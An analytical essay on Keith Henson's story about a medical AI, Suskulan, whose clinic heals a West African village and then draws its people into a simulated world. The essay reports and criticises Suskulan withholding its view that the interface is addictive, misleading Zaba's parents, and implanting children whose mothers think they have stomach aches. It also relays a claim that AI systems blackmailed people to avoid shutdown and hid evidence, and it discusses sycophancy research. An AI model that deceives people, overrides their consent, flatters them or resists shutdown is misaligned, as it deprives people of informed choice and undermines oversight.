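# Keith Henson's "The Clinic Seed – Africa": a benevolent medical AI and the village it empties

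## The story, its author and where it appeared

"The Clinic Seed – Africa" is a science-fiction short story by Keith Henson (2007). It takes place in the 2040s in a tata, a walled settlement of the Tamberma people of West Africa, where two travellers leave a "clinic seed", a 240-kilogram package of tiny machines that grows into a working clinic. Suskulan, the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs the clinic, heals the people who come to it. Later it opens a simulated world to them, and by the spring of 2046 the tata is empty. The villagers live in the simulation and talk about the physical world as somewhere they might visit. The ending can be read as a rescue or a loss, and the usual test for stories about powerful machines, whether the machine is hostile, doesn't help to decide between them because Suskulan means the villagers well throughout.

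### An engineer among the Extropians

Henson, born in 1942, is an American electrical engineer. In 1975 he and his first wife, Carolyn Meinel, founded the L5 Society to promote human settlements in space. He then wrote two papers on manufacturing in space with Eric Drexler, who later became the best-known theorist of nanotechnology. Drexler also convinced him that nanotechnology could make cryonics work. Cryonics means storing people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Henson signed up with the cryonics organisation Alcor in 1985, with his wife and their two-year-old daughter, and later learned enough surgery to put several of Alcor's patients on cardiac bypass. He has also written a good deal on memetics, the study of how ideas spread and compete.

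The Extropian movement shared most of these interests. Extropians are transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, says the desire for new capacities is as ancient as the species. The Extropians, who organised from the late 1980s around principles written by the philosopher Max More, looked to particular technologies to fulfil that desire, including life extension, nanotechnology and much greater computing power. The web essay *Extropianism* also presents the movement as a response to the pessimism of the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who expected population to outgrow the food supply.

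Outsiders found the Extropians strange. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), which introduced them to readers of the British newspaper *The Observer*, opens in a Los Angeles flat with a young man describing the body he hopes to inhabit after uploading his mind. The newspaper billed the group as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". Henson was connected with the movement from early on. He and Arel Lucas published an article in its magazine, *Extropy*, in 1989, and he was still posting to Extropian mailing lists in 2026.

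The plot uses some of the movement's stock ideas, including nanomachines, which are machines measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In the story, swarms of them enter a patient through the skin and lungs, repair tissue cell by cell and monitor neurons as they fire. Machines with those abilities are still hypothetical.

Uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer that reproduces how the brain works. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways it might happen, either by gradually replacing parts of the brain or by scanning the brain and loading the scan into a computer. Henson's version differs from the usual picture because a person can also return to a biological brain and remember what happened while away from it.

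A Friendly AI is an AI designed so that its goals and actions benefit people. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. The builders have to give the AI good intentions before it becomes powerful, because they may not be able to correct it later. Suskulan is a fictional attempt at such an AI, with a few selected human traits, including a wish for others to think well of it.

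### A chapter of a longer book

The story appeared in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, Volume 2, Issue 2, in the second quarter of 2007. Terasem Movement, Inc., a transhumanist organisation in Florida, published the journal. Its editor-in-chief was Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur who had started businesses in satellite radio and chaired a biotechnology company. The issue's only contributors are Woolf, Rothblatt and Henson (2007). Nancy Woolf, a neuroscientist, contributed a lecture on how nanotechnology might one day treat bipolar disorder by altering microtubules, the protein filaments inside neurons. Rothblatt's essay argues that something is alive because of how it handles information and treats others, whatever its chemistry, and that a software being that met her criteria would have a right to life.

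Henson's story begins on the page after Rothblatt's essay ends, so anyone reading in order came to it with the case for living software fresh in mind. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2019), in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, describes transhumanist immortality projects as aiming at a future in which mind, life and nonlife are no longer separate categories. Henson's story dramatises the merging of categories that Rothblatt argues for. The journal was a sympathetic place to publish a story in which people leave their bodies behind, so its choice of the piece is little evidence of how more sceptical readers would have received it.

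Henson was in legal trouble at the time. He had spent years picketing and criticising the Church of Scientology, and a California jury had convicted him of interfering with a religion, a misdemeanour. Instead of serving a six-month sentence, he went to Canada and asked for asylum, which Canada refused. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called his trial unfair. Arizona authorities arrested him in early 2007 and released him on bond. The story's web pages are dated 7 May 2007. The next day, he went back to jail after a court hearing and stayed there until September.

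According to the biographical note under the story, Henson started a "post-singularity novel" while in hiding. Such a novel is set after the singularity, a hypothetical point beyond which machine intelligence advances faster than people can follow.

"The Clinic Seed – Africa" is very probably part of that novel. Henson intended the story for a web-book called *Standard Gauge*, to be posted on his own site, and its last page ends with links to "Chapter One" and "Chapter Three", which suggests that the story is the second chapter. The biographical note does not give the novel's title, but it says that one chapter took so much research that it became a conference presentation on a space elevator, a cable for lifting cargo from the ground into orbit. The story's clinic gets its network connection through a transponder attached to a ring in geosynchronous orbit, which would fit a world with space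 elevators. The journal therefore most likely printed the second chapter of an unfinished book as a free-standing story. Other chapters may have said more about the "ravaged" Africa and the Foundation, the body that distributes the seeds, which this one mentions only in passing.

### From seed to clinic

Two of the Foundation's fieldworkers, Lothar and Mabo, trade the seed to the elders of the tata for a fetish, a ritual object made with a monkey skull. The elders are sure they got the better of the bargain, and the two men are happy to let them think so. As they drive off, Lothar's hair slowly turns black and Mabo's turns white, because they swap roles from one village to the next. They joke about a leopard that urinated on a tyre of their Land Rover.

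Henson describes the clinic's growth as an engineer would, in terms of power, heat and materials. Once the seed has water for cooling, it sends up a stalk that reaches two metres within minutes and opens a black solar collector. The AI wakes when 2 kilowatts are available. The seed then pushes roots down to groundwater and enlarges the collector, and by noon it has 40 kilowatts. Throughout, it vents steam to shed the waste heat of its assembly. It builds a dish, connects to the African network and receives a permanent address. It then makes up a name for itself from "Susan", who led the team that worked on its psychology, and "skull", after the object used to pay for it. A database on Tamberma culture indicates that the villagers will accept the clinic most readily as an old male spirit, and from this point on Henson refers to it as "he".

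Over the next five days Suskulan builds most of the clinic underneath the village. The collector draws in carbon dioxide, and the machines strip out the carbon and form it into sheets of diamond. Water pumped in at high pressure lifts the ground, and arches and beams grow in the water to hold up the roof. Most of the water then returns to the aquifer, leaving a space of 10,000 cubic metres and the whole tata a metre higher. The villagers see a round house with a keyhole-shaped door and a water tap beside it. Exactly a week after planting, the door opens, and the elders hang a fetish over it and send in the sickest first.

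The first patient is K'rekou, a five-year-old boy with a painful abdominal mass caused by a parasitic worm. Suskulan already has his DNA because he touched a sticky patch on the seed, and it has used the network's idle computers to simulate how a healthy K'rekou would have grown to age five. Suskulan treats him by comparing his body with the simulated one and removing the differences. Such fast repair gives off heat, so the clinic temporarily replaces his blood with a circulating substitute just above freezing. Henson had worked on cryonics teams, which do something similar when they cool a patient. The parasites are gone by 11:15, and by noon the boy is awake and wants to play with his friends.

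Within five months everyone in the tata has been on the table. Suskulan makes the oldest patients slightly younger at each visit. Only one person dies, a boy who is alone and far from the village, and nobody finds his body for several weeks.

Then, in a long dry season, the spring fails, the crops shrivel and the surviving animals move south. As people grow gaunt they go to the clinic, which restores their body fat directly from its chemical stores. When the rains return, they cause a record flood, and only the extra metre of height keeps the tata from being swept away. Suskulan adds another half metre. The clinic began as a place to take the sick, but by the next dry season it has brought the whole village through a drought and a flood, and the villagers are used to it.

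In December 2042 the planting teams reach the Cape of Good Hope. Africa now has just under a million clinics, one for every 350 inhabitants, which implies a population of about 350 million. That is well under half the continent's population when the story appeared. Henson writes of "decimated" cities, so the clinics arrive after a very large catastrophe. The Foundation plans to reach every human group before the end of 2044, and Lothar and Mabo can choose South America, New Guinea or Australia for their next posting.

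### Zaba and the spirit world

Suskulan receives a major upgrade in May 2043. Its first serious patient after the upgrade is Zaba, a 12-year-old girl who was working in a garden when someone shot her through the spine, probably with an AK-47. The clinic moves her body 30 metres underground and cools it almost to freezing. It leaves a replica of her on the table above for her parents' sake. The replica is made of utility fog, a cloud of tiny linked machines that can take the shape of an object or a body.

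The nanomachines map all of Zaba's neural circuits and the connections between her cells, whereas they had only put K'rekou's brain to sleep. They then bring her back to consciousness while her body is still cold. At first her mind runs partly in her own brain and partly in the machines, which also stand in for her eyes and ears. Soon it runs on a swarm of fast computers, while other machines keep writing her new memories into the cold brain. She talks to her parents through an imaginary telephone, and from the next day through the replica, whose hand her mother can hold.

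Zaba asks how the healing works. Suskulan tells her that she would have to learn to read, and learn another language, before she could understand the answer, and warns that this will change her and the rest of the village. She says yes, and the narrator remarks that her answer decided the fate of the tata.

Zaba learns quickly, partly because the machines can build memories directly and partly because her mind is running at about ten times normal speed. She lives through about ninety days while nine pass in the village. She reads her own language within hours, speaks fluent English after 15 of her days, has the equivalent of an eighth-grade education after 30, and roughly understands the physics and chemistry behind nanotechnology by day 60. Suskulan could run her mind faster but holds back so that she does not grow too distant from her family.

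At the end her brain warms up and takes over from the computers without a break in her awareness. She walks out with no trace of the wound except a few misconnected nerves in one foot. She has got used to talking to Suskulan without speaking, so she asks to keep an interface, made of nanomachines that stay in her brain and let her continue the silent conversation, though only close to the clinic. Over the next month the other children, aged 5 to 15, get interfaces too. The villagers call what lies on the other side of the interface the spirit world. The elders come to ask whether Suskulan can stop anyone else from being shot.

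By the last part of the story, only a few families are left in the tata. Zaba visits them in person, returns to the spirit world and has no wish to leave it again. In December 2045, two and a half years after the upgrade, people with physical bodies are rare in the village, and the depopulation is spreading south along the routes the planting teams once drove. Suskulan keeps the houses weatherproof and sweeps up the fallen palm fronds.

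In May 2046, a few months after the last family has gone, Suskulan gathers the elders in a simulation of the old clinic. Some of them now live in simulated palaces with dozens of servants. Suskulan shows them video of a leopard, the same one that had marked the Land Rover, nosing around their empty houses. It reminds them that the tata is still theirs, as is the clinic, since they paid for it, and asks whether they would mind if the leopard slept in the tata. One elder asks whether Suskulan will chase the leopard out when they come back to visit. Suskulan promises that it will, so they agree, and the leopard lives in the tata for the rest of its life.

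### Who has read it

The story has left few traces, and the clearest come from Henson himself. Terasem put it online for free across six web pages, and the complete issue also exists as a single document with a 2009 copyright line on its cover. The story was therefore easy to find, but there is no sign of reviews or a following in the surviving record.

Henson was still thinking about the story eighteen years later, when Drexler sent out a newsletter in November 2025 arguing that people's intuitions about intelligence come from evolved creatures and mislead them about AI. Henson (2025), in *Fwd: Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, forwarded it to two Extropian mailing lists, recalled the human motives he had given the AI in "The Clinic Seed", and asked the other members how that could go wrong. Eleven days later, one list's archive showed 11 views and no replies. The count excludes people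 who read the message by email or on the other list, but it suggests the audience was small.

The story's central device came up again in March 2026, without mention of the story's title. A message by John Clark (2026), in *Chemical Brain Preservation*, quotes Henson as saying that he had "muddled" the debate over uploading by proposing that people could move into the uploaded state and out again with continuous memory. Zaba does this during her nine days under the village. Clark wanted to discuss how best to preserve brains, and the thread turned to that instead.

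## What the clinic's AI wants, and whether its motives are safe

Suskulan's designers gave it some human motives and left others out. In the passage where the seed gets its permanent network address, Henson says the AI can feel happy, "even smug", about having an address that no other clinic shares. It has other "carefully selected" human traits, of which Henson names one, a wish for the good opinion of its peers, both humans and other clinics. It also has "a few unhuman limits", which Henson doesn't list in that passage. These limits matter a great deal because Suskulan can make anything it needs, including copies of itself, and its nanomachines can enter any brain in the village.

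Suskulan's wish to be well thought of shows early. After curing K'rekou, the boy with the parasitic worm, it reports its first case and receives congratulations from other clinics and humans. Over the next few months it enjoys serving the villagers and is extremely good at it.

Zaba's request to be taught is harder for Suskulan, which pauses before answering. The pause is short for her but very long for a machine that thinks so fast. Suskulan uses it to project what will happen and to consider the "unstated (though obvious) reason" for its recent upgrade. Then it sighs and says yes. It warns her about the change to come, admits that she may not like it, and reminds her that she could sleep until she is healed instead.

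Suskulan hesitated even though Zaba plainly hoped for a yes, so it must be weighing something besides being liked. The mention of the upgrade raises the uncomfortable possibility that whoever sent it expected this outcome for the villages, and that Suskulan is carrying out their plan with some regret. If so, its kindness is less reassuring than it seems, because other people can change what it is able to do, and perhaps what it wants, by sending new software.

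After Zaba recovers, Suskulan sends its peers another "strictly factual" report, and this time nobody replies. Henson suggests that heavy report traffic may be the reason. The same peers had praised a routine cure, but they say nothing about the decision that will empty the village. A reply might not have helped much. Many of the peers are clinics grown from the same kind of seed, and the villages along the planting routes empty too, which suggests that the other clinics were making the same choice.

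### Approval, requests and interests

Calling Suskulan benevolent could mean that it wants people's approval, that it gives them what they ask for, or that it serves their interests over a lifetime. K'rekou's treatment fits all three meanings. His mother wants him cured, she is astounded at the change in him, and he is better off for the rest of his life. The meanings diverge when Zaba, healed and about to go home, asks to keep the interface.

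Suskulan is designed to want approval, which gives the villagers some protection, because they would think badly of an AI that hurt or forced them. But they would disapprove only of harms they notice and mind, and Suskulan has unusual power over what people mind. When Zaba first wakes, unable to feel her body, she is calm because the nanomachines in her brain are acting as tranquillisers. That is good medicine for a frightened child, but it also means that an AI that wants people's good opinion has the tools to produce it directly. Nothing in the scenes with Zaba suggests that Suskulan does so. If something in its design prevents this, the most likely candidate is one of the unhuman limits, so the villagers' safety may depend more on those limits than on Suskulan's wish to be liked.

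Suskulan also grants requests generously. It teaches Zaba, tells her she can visit even when she isn't hurt, lets her keep the interface and agrees to give the other children one too. The elders who end up in palaces have simulated companions as well as servants. The value of this generosity depends on how well people understood what they were asking for, which is a question of consent.

It is much less clear whether Suskulan serves the villagers' interests over a lifetime, but there is good evidence that it tries to. It feeds them through a drought, and it holds back Zaba's learning so that she won't grow away from her family. It keeps the houses in repair when almost nobody is left to admire the work, which is hard to explain as a bid for approval. An AI that only wanted to please the elders could also have avoided the subject of ownership, but Suskulan raises it unprompted at the end,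 and Henson writes that the reminder makes them a little uncomfortable.

One of Suskulan's unfinished thoughts counts against this. When Zaba asks to take the interface home, Suskulan thinks, "There is nothing so addictive . . ." and then tells her, "You may." It warns her only that the connection won't reach as far as her garden. Suskulan seems to believe that the interface, or the world it gives access to, will be very hard to give up, but doesn't tell her. A human doctor who thought this about a drug and prescribed it without saying so would have failed the patient, however much the patient wanted it.

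A defender of Suskulan could reply that it had warned Zaba nine days earlier that learning would change her in ways she couldn't foresee. "Addictive" may also be meant wryly, as when people call a novel addictive. If life in the spirit world is good for people, being unable to leave it alone is no great harm, though that depends on whether the people who moved there survived the move. This defence could be right about the outcome, but it doesn't explain why Suskulan kept the thought to itself.

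### How could it go wrong?

Henson himself asked the mailing lists this question on 21 November 2025. He described the AI's motives as "mainly seeking the good opinion of humans and other AIs" and said the design had seemed like a good idea. The Drexler newsletter he was forwarding contains a fairly direct answer.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, starts from the principle that a selection process determines what comes to exist. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to survive passes nothing on, so every animal mind is built around survival. AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does better on training tasks, and they keep the architectures and training methods that produce useful systems. A system's own persistence never counts in its favour. Drexler thinks the usual result is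 "responsive agency", in which the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role and needs no drive to survive.

Drexler allows for exceptions, such as developers deliberately building in survival drives. Language models also learn from a lot of text by and about people who want to live and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts it. Drexler thinks developers can alter such learned patterns more easily than they could alter a drive that organised the whole system. He also objects to the familiar argument that any very intelligent machine will seek self-preservation and resources, because it holds only for a machine that is already acting on some final goal, a condition that many people who use the argument forget.

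Developers do select for usefulness and appeal to people. Drexler compares this to breeding dogs and cattle, but he doesn't find the comparison reassuring. The main danger he sees is that AI will evolve towards "pleasing humans", with catastrophic results for people's agency, capability, judgement and values. His example is social media, where algorithms that companies tuned for engagement produced addiction and polarisation without having any hostile aims.

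This comes close to describing the tata, where Suskulan pleases everyone and the village empties. Drexler's remedy is to split large tasks among separate systems. Some draw up plans, others assess them, people choose, and further systems carry out the choice within fixed limits while monitors report back. Henson's design puts much of this work into one mind. When Zaba asks to learn, Suskulan alone forecasts the consequences, decides how much of the forecast to tell her, teaches her and writes the report, while she makes the choice without seeing the forecast.

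*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing AI as humanlike, as a cornerstone of Drexler's thinking. He would presumably object to giving an AI a human wish for esteem. But others take the idea seriously. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers how to motivate an artificial general intelligence with something like human social instincts, though its author warns that the ideas need much more scrutiny.

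Two members of the list replied to Henson's message the next day. One of them, John Clark, was surprised that Drexler was still making this argument when AI systems had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off, copied themselves to other servers and tried to hide the evidence. Clark argued that anything that does one thing rather than another for a reason has goals, at least temporary ones, and that an intelligent system will see that it can't achieve them while it is off. He also argued that no mind could work with a single fixed goal, because it would risk getting stuck in an endless loop, and that boredom evolved to prevent this.

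Clark's examples count against any claim that AI systems never act to preserve themselves. They are weaker evidence against Drexler's claim, which is about what arises by default, because he expects imitation and particular training methods to produce some such behaviour. The two disagree most over how reassuring that distinction is.

Brent Allsop divided motives into logical ones, such as seeing that it is better to exist than not, and phenomenal ones, which come from felt joys that evolution gave to animals. In Allsop's view, computers lack these joys, but intelligent enough ones could work out the logical motives by reasoning and might then want to find out what a joy feels like. One of his logical motives is that being social is better than being lonely. This is the closest either reply came to discussing Suskulan's wish for good opinion, and neither discussed how that wish could go wrong.

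The argument they did have continues outside the mailing list. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the Davos conference that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also thinks they can. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want*, sides with Drexler and says that today's systems want only what people have programmed into them. The dispute matters less for Suskulan than it might seem, because nobody in the tata threatens to switch the clinic off, and the village would empty just the same whether or not Suskulan cared about its own survival.

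### When developers train for approval

Some evidence now bears on Henson's question. As far as anyone knows, no language model has Suskulan's inner life, but developers train models partly on whether people like their answers. One known result is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers.

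The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing it fully on Monday.

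During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the training process scores them, and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

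This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. We can be more confident about the decision to release, because OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it had set aside its testers' doubts when users approved. In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would probably catch flattery that people tire of, but it wouldn't catch a case like the tata's, where the elders are still satisfied in their palaces months after the last family has gone.

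A Stanford group, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), tested how sycophancy affects the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The final version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

They first measured how common the behaviour was across 11 models, and found that the AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the community had decided that the poster had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer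 was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed one version of the AI to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

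| Experiment | Participants | How far people felt in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic AI with people who got the other one. In the live chat, the first difference was about one point on a seven-point scale and the second about half a point. Neither the reply's tone nor its label significantly affected these results.

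People also preferred the AI that had backed them. Cheng and colleagues found that, in the imagined disputes with varied tone and in the live chats, participants rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They called it objective about as often as other participants did the critical version.

The word "dependence" in the title overstates the evidence, which is only what people said they would do after a single session. Nobody checked whether they came back. The live-chat experiment compared an AI instructed to approve with one instructed to disapprove, so it can't show how either would compare with a balanced adviser. The researchers tested the 11 commercial models between March and August 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones. None of this undermines the finding that matters most for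 Henson's question. People trusted and preferred the AI that left them less willing to repair a quarrel, so their good opinion of it was a poor guide to whether it was helping them.

Suskulan is a better adviser than those models in one important way. Before it teaches Zaba, it tells her something she may not want to hear and gives her a way out, whereas the models often reassured people who were in the wrong. The behaviour also has a different source. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and training rewards that answer whether or not it deserved approval. Someone who wants to be well thought of may also want to deserve it, and may then risk annoying people for their own good. Suskulan seems to have some of that motive when it sighs and warns Zaba. When she asks for the interface nine days later, it has a more specific warning in mind but simply gives her what she wants.

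## Whether the villagers consented

Zaba asked to keep the interface and Suskulan let her, so a defender of the clinic can say the choice was hers. In much of what happens in the tata, people ask and Suskulan agrees. Modern medical ethics, however, usually treats a patient's consent as valid only if the patient has the relevant information, is competent to weigh it, is under no undue pressure, and can withdraw later.

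### The elders, the boy in the north and the sticky patch

The elders who trade a fetish for the seed are competent adults and nobody threatens them, but they lack information. Although Lothar and Mabo's parting instructions are accurate, nothing in them would lead an elder to expect machines that enter the brain. The elders hear more from villages to the north before the door opens, and Henson says they know what to expect by then, but they would have expected a clinic that cured people. Suskulan could run a patient's mind outside the brain only after its later upgrade, and by then everyone in the village had been a patient. On its first day it had registered for updates with a "home" far around the world, so the elders had in effect agreed to whatever home might send.

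The pressure on the villagers also grew after the trade. Henson calls the water tap beside the clinic door an "inducement", and it was a mild one while the tata had its own spring. Then a drought, which Suskulan didn't cause, dried up the spring, and the village could hardly do without the clinic as it could have in the first month.

A village far to the north came closer to informed consent. Its elders realised they were out of their depth and told a ten-year-old who was good with computers to find out what a clinic seed did. Lothar and Mabo had to set up more bandwidth for him and spend several days explaining the project to him and the elders. The elders came to understand the offer "to some extent", and insisted on paying with the village's most valuable possession, an artwork fit for a museum. This is some evidence that people who know more about the seed still want it. But the boy understood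 far more than he told the elders or the visitors, and he may have kept back the part that mattered. Lothar remembers the episode as "awful", and it put the team behind schedule. Since the teams are moving down Africa and leaving a seed in every village, it is hard to see what a refusal would have achieved.

Nobody agreed to let the clinic have their genome. The clinic sent everyone's genome over the network, including K'rekou's, which it took from a sticky patch he touched. His mother would surely have agreed if someone had explained that the clinic needed it to cure him. But K'rekou was five and didn't consent by touching the patch, and the clinic had everyone's genome before anyone became a patient. This is the clearest breach of consent in the story and probably the least harmful.

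### What Zaba agreed to

Zaba arrives near death, and no other treatment could save her. Doctors anywhere would operate on an unconscious child in that state, and her parents have brought her to the clinic for treatment. Zaba would have died if Suskulan had insisted on a full explanation first. This defence covers the repair of her spine but not her education. By the time she asks how the healing works, her life is no longer at stake, and she could choose to sleep instead and lose only the knowledge.

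Zaba has much more freedom to choose than information about what she is choosing. Suskulan warns her that she can't foresee the change, so she knows there is a risk but not what it is. Some of this is hard to explain because her language lacks the words. The essay that Rothblatt printed just before the story describes consensual communication as one party framing and conveying an idea, the other understanding it and framing a reply, and the first understanding the reply. Zaba can't understand the idea until she has had the lessons, but she has to decide about the lessons before she has them. Still, Suskulan could have put some of its forecast in ordinary words. Zaba could understand that the other children may want what she has, or that people may stop living in the village.

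Her competence to consent is also doubtful. She is 12, and the nanomachines had tranquillised her when she woke. She answers "firmly", but that shows little about her judgement when they may still be damping her fear. Doctors normally want a parent's permission as well as a child's agreement. Her parents had just spent an hour talking to her and had promised to return the next day, so Suskulan could have let her sleep until then and asked them.

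Zaba's parents would have been poorly placed to answer, because Suskulan had misled them. It told them that Zaba's spirit was nearby and would be back in her body the next day, but the next day they were still holding the replica's hand. Suskulan clearly meant to comfort them and may have been translating the truth into terms they knew, but they couldn't object to something they didn't know was happening.

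Even a well-informed adult in Zaba's place could have consented only for herself. Suskulan's warning covers everyone in the tata, but Suskulan starts the lessons without consulting any of the others.

### The children who slipped away

Zaba goes home with instructions not to flaunt her new knowledge to adults, and Suskulan has helped her build temporary inhibitions into her mind to make sure she doesn't. She is free to talk to the other children, who are fascinated. Suskulan agrees to give them interfaces too. These take several days to a week to establish themselves in a brain at normal temperature. Some children get their mothers to bring them in for "belly pain", and others slip away to the clinic for an hour.

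The clinic can remove single atoms of lead from a wound, so it can tell whether a child has a stomach ache. Suskulan must have known that mothers were bringing their children to be treated for stomach aches while it gave them brain implants. The youngest children were five, too young to consent to a brain implant under any ordinary medical standard. Their parents could have agreed or refused, but Zaba was hiding the facts from them.

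Zaba might reasonably want to keep her education secret, since her parents had worried that the shooting might have lowered her value as a bride. But her right to keep a secret about her own mind doesn't justify putting machines into other people's children.

The defence is stronger on whether the villagers could withdraw. Zaba goes back to visit in person, and in Henson's last scene the elders still own the tata and can return whenever they like. But although the houses are sound, the neighbours have gone, and anyone who returns alone will have to live without them. The elder who raises the subject talks only about visiting. Suskulan also consults the owners rather late, and only about the leopard.

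### The journal's own standard

The story's first publisher used consent as its test for cases like this. An editor's note to a lecture by Natasha Vita-More defines geoethical nanotechnology by its "consensual decision-making process". Rothblatt had outlined its principles in a 2005 lecture, *Alternative Models for Managing Self-Replicating Nanotechnology*. Rothblatt (2007) returned to them in the issue after Henson's with *The Geoethics of Self-Replicating Biomedical Nanotechnology for Cryonic Revival*, which extends three principles of medical ethics to technologies that could affect the whole planet.

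The principle of consent requires everyone affected by a procedure to actively agree to it. People disagree about what is beneficial, so Rothblatt lets the affected person decide, because anyone who consents to something believes, by definition, that it will benefit them. For self-replicating medical machines, governments or a body they appoint, such as the World Health Organization, must give consent. Equipoise, the counterpart of justice, gives the people who bear a technology's risks a stake in its benefits. Assurance, which corresponds to peer review, requires independent oversight of developers, since even well-meaning ones may cut corners.

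From these Rothblatt derives a rule for anyone who wants to use self-replicating medical nanomachines. The Foundation's programme compares with it as follows.

| Principle | What Rothblatt asks of the developer | What the Foundation does |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Show regulators that the procedure is fail-safe | Bargains with village elders |
| Equipoise | Bring health care and monitoring to populations that lack them | Plants a clinic in every village |
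| Assurance | Fund an outside auditor under a long contract that the developer can't cancel | Apparently relies on the clinics' own reports |

The Foundation does very well on equipoise. Rothblatt budgets about $1 billion a year for 100,000 basic health stations in poor regions, each a prefabricated, solar-powered building with a local health worker. The Foundation puts nearly a million far more capable clinics into Africa alone. It fails Rothblatt's standard on consent, but Rothblatt's plan also uses health care as an inducement, since the offer of treatment is partly meant to bring people in for checks on whether stray nanomachines have spread.

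A large benefit doesn't make up for missing consent, however. In the 2005 lecture, Rothblatt considered self-replicating machines for disaster relief, which is close to what the story's "ravaged" continent receives. Rothblatt still required the agreement of the victims' representatives. In the story, the elders who deal with the Foundation don't know what they are getting, and no outside body seems able to stop the Foundation.

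The rule would also have kept the machines inside the clinic. Rothblatt suggests a radio signal that shuts them down at the boundary of the operating suite, or a "heartbeat" signal that they need to keep working and that reaches only as far as the suite. Zaba walks home with the machines in her head. Either safeguard would have stopped them at the door, and she could have talked to Suskulan in the spirit world only by returning to the clinic when it had no other patient. Interfaces would have spread more slowly, and the mothers might have noticed their children queuing at the clinic.

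But Rothblatt is mainly guarding against machines that run out of control, and Suskulan's machines never do. Even if a health ministry had found every clinic safe, the tata might still have emptied. The standard isn't settled either, since the word "geoethics" has no consistent definition, according to *Updating Geoethics*, an article from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technologies. The Foundation fails a test that one person proposed, though the story's publisher applied that test to this kind of technology.

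### How a village can end without anyone choosing it

Even if every adult in the tata had given perfect consent to their own move, the village could still have ended against the wishes of many of them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. The illustration below doesn't come from Henson's story.

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, each person leaves once a certain number of others have left. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 leaves unprompted, which leads the person with threshold 1 to leave, then the person with threshold 2, and so on. The last villager would have stayed if even one neighbour had, but leaves once the other 99 are gone.

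If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still leave, but the other 99 would stay, because each of them needs to see at least two departures. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of attitudes would find practically no difference between this village and the one that empties. But if any of the 99 then left for some private reason, the count would reach two and all the others would follow.

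Each step in this chain can be sensible. When someone leaves, the remaining villagers have one less friend and one less person to work the fields, and they would have more company in the spirit world. Half the people in the model would stay as long as half the village did. They might well have voted to keep the village going, but each person decided separately and they never held a vote. Rothblatt's essay in the same issue as the story allows for this when it says that life forms "can cooperate in their own destruction".

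The model only partly fits the story. If the result depended on one person's threshold, some villages would empty and others nearby would survive. But villages empty all along the planting routes, so the pull of the spirit world must be strong almost everywhere.

### Was it ordained?

After Zaba says yes, the narrator remarks that "something like this had been ordained" since the trade for the seed. He then traces it back to the Foundation's plan, to the release of an early clinic design under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work, and finally to the first proto-humans who found that a broken stone could cut through hide.

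Each of these events helped make the next one possible, but that doesn't make the ending inevitable. Stone tools also led to thousands of years of villages without clinics. A better argument for the narrator's view is that the clinic would have repeated its offer. If each patient independently had a one-in-ten chance of accepting lessons like Zaba's, the chance that at least one of 20 would accept is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Those numbers are invented, but in the story Zaba's acceptance alone is enough to change the village, and a refusal would have lasted only until the next curious child.

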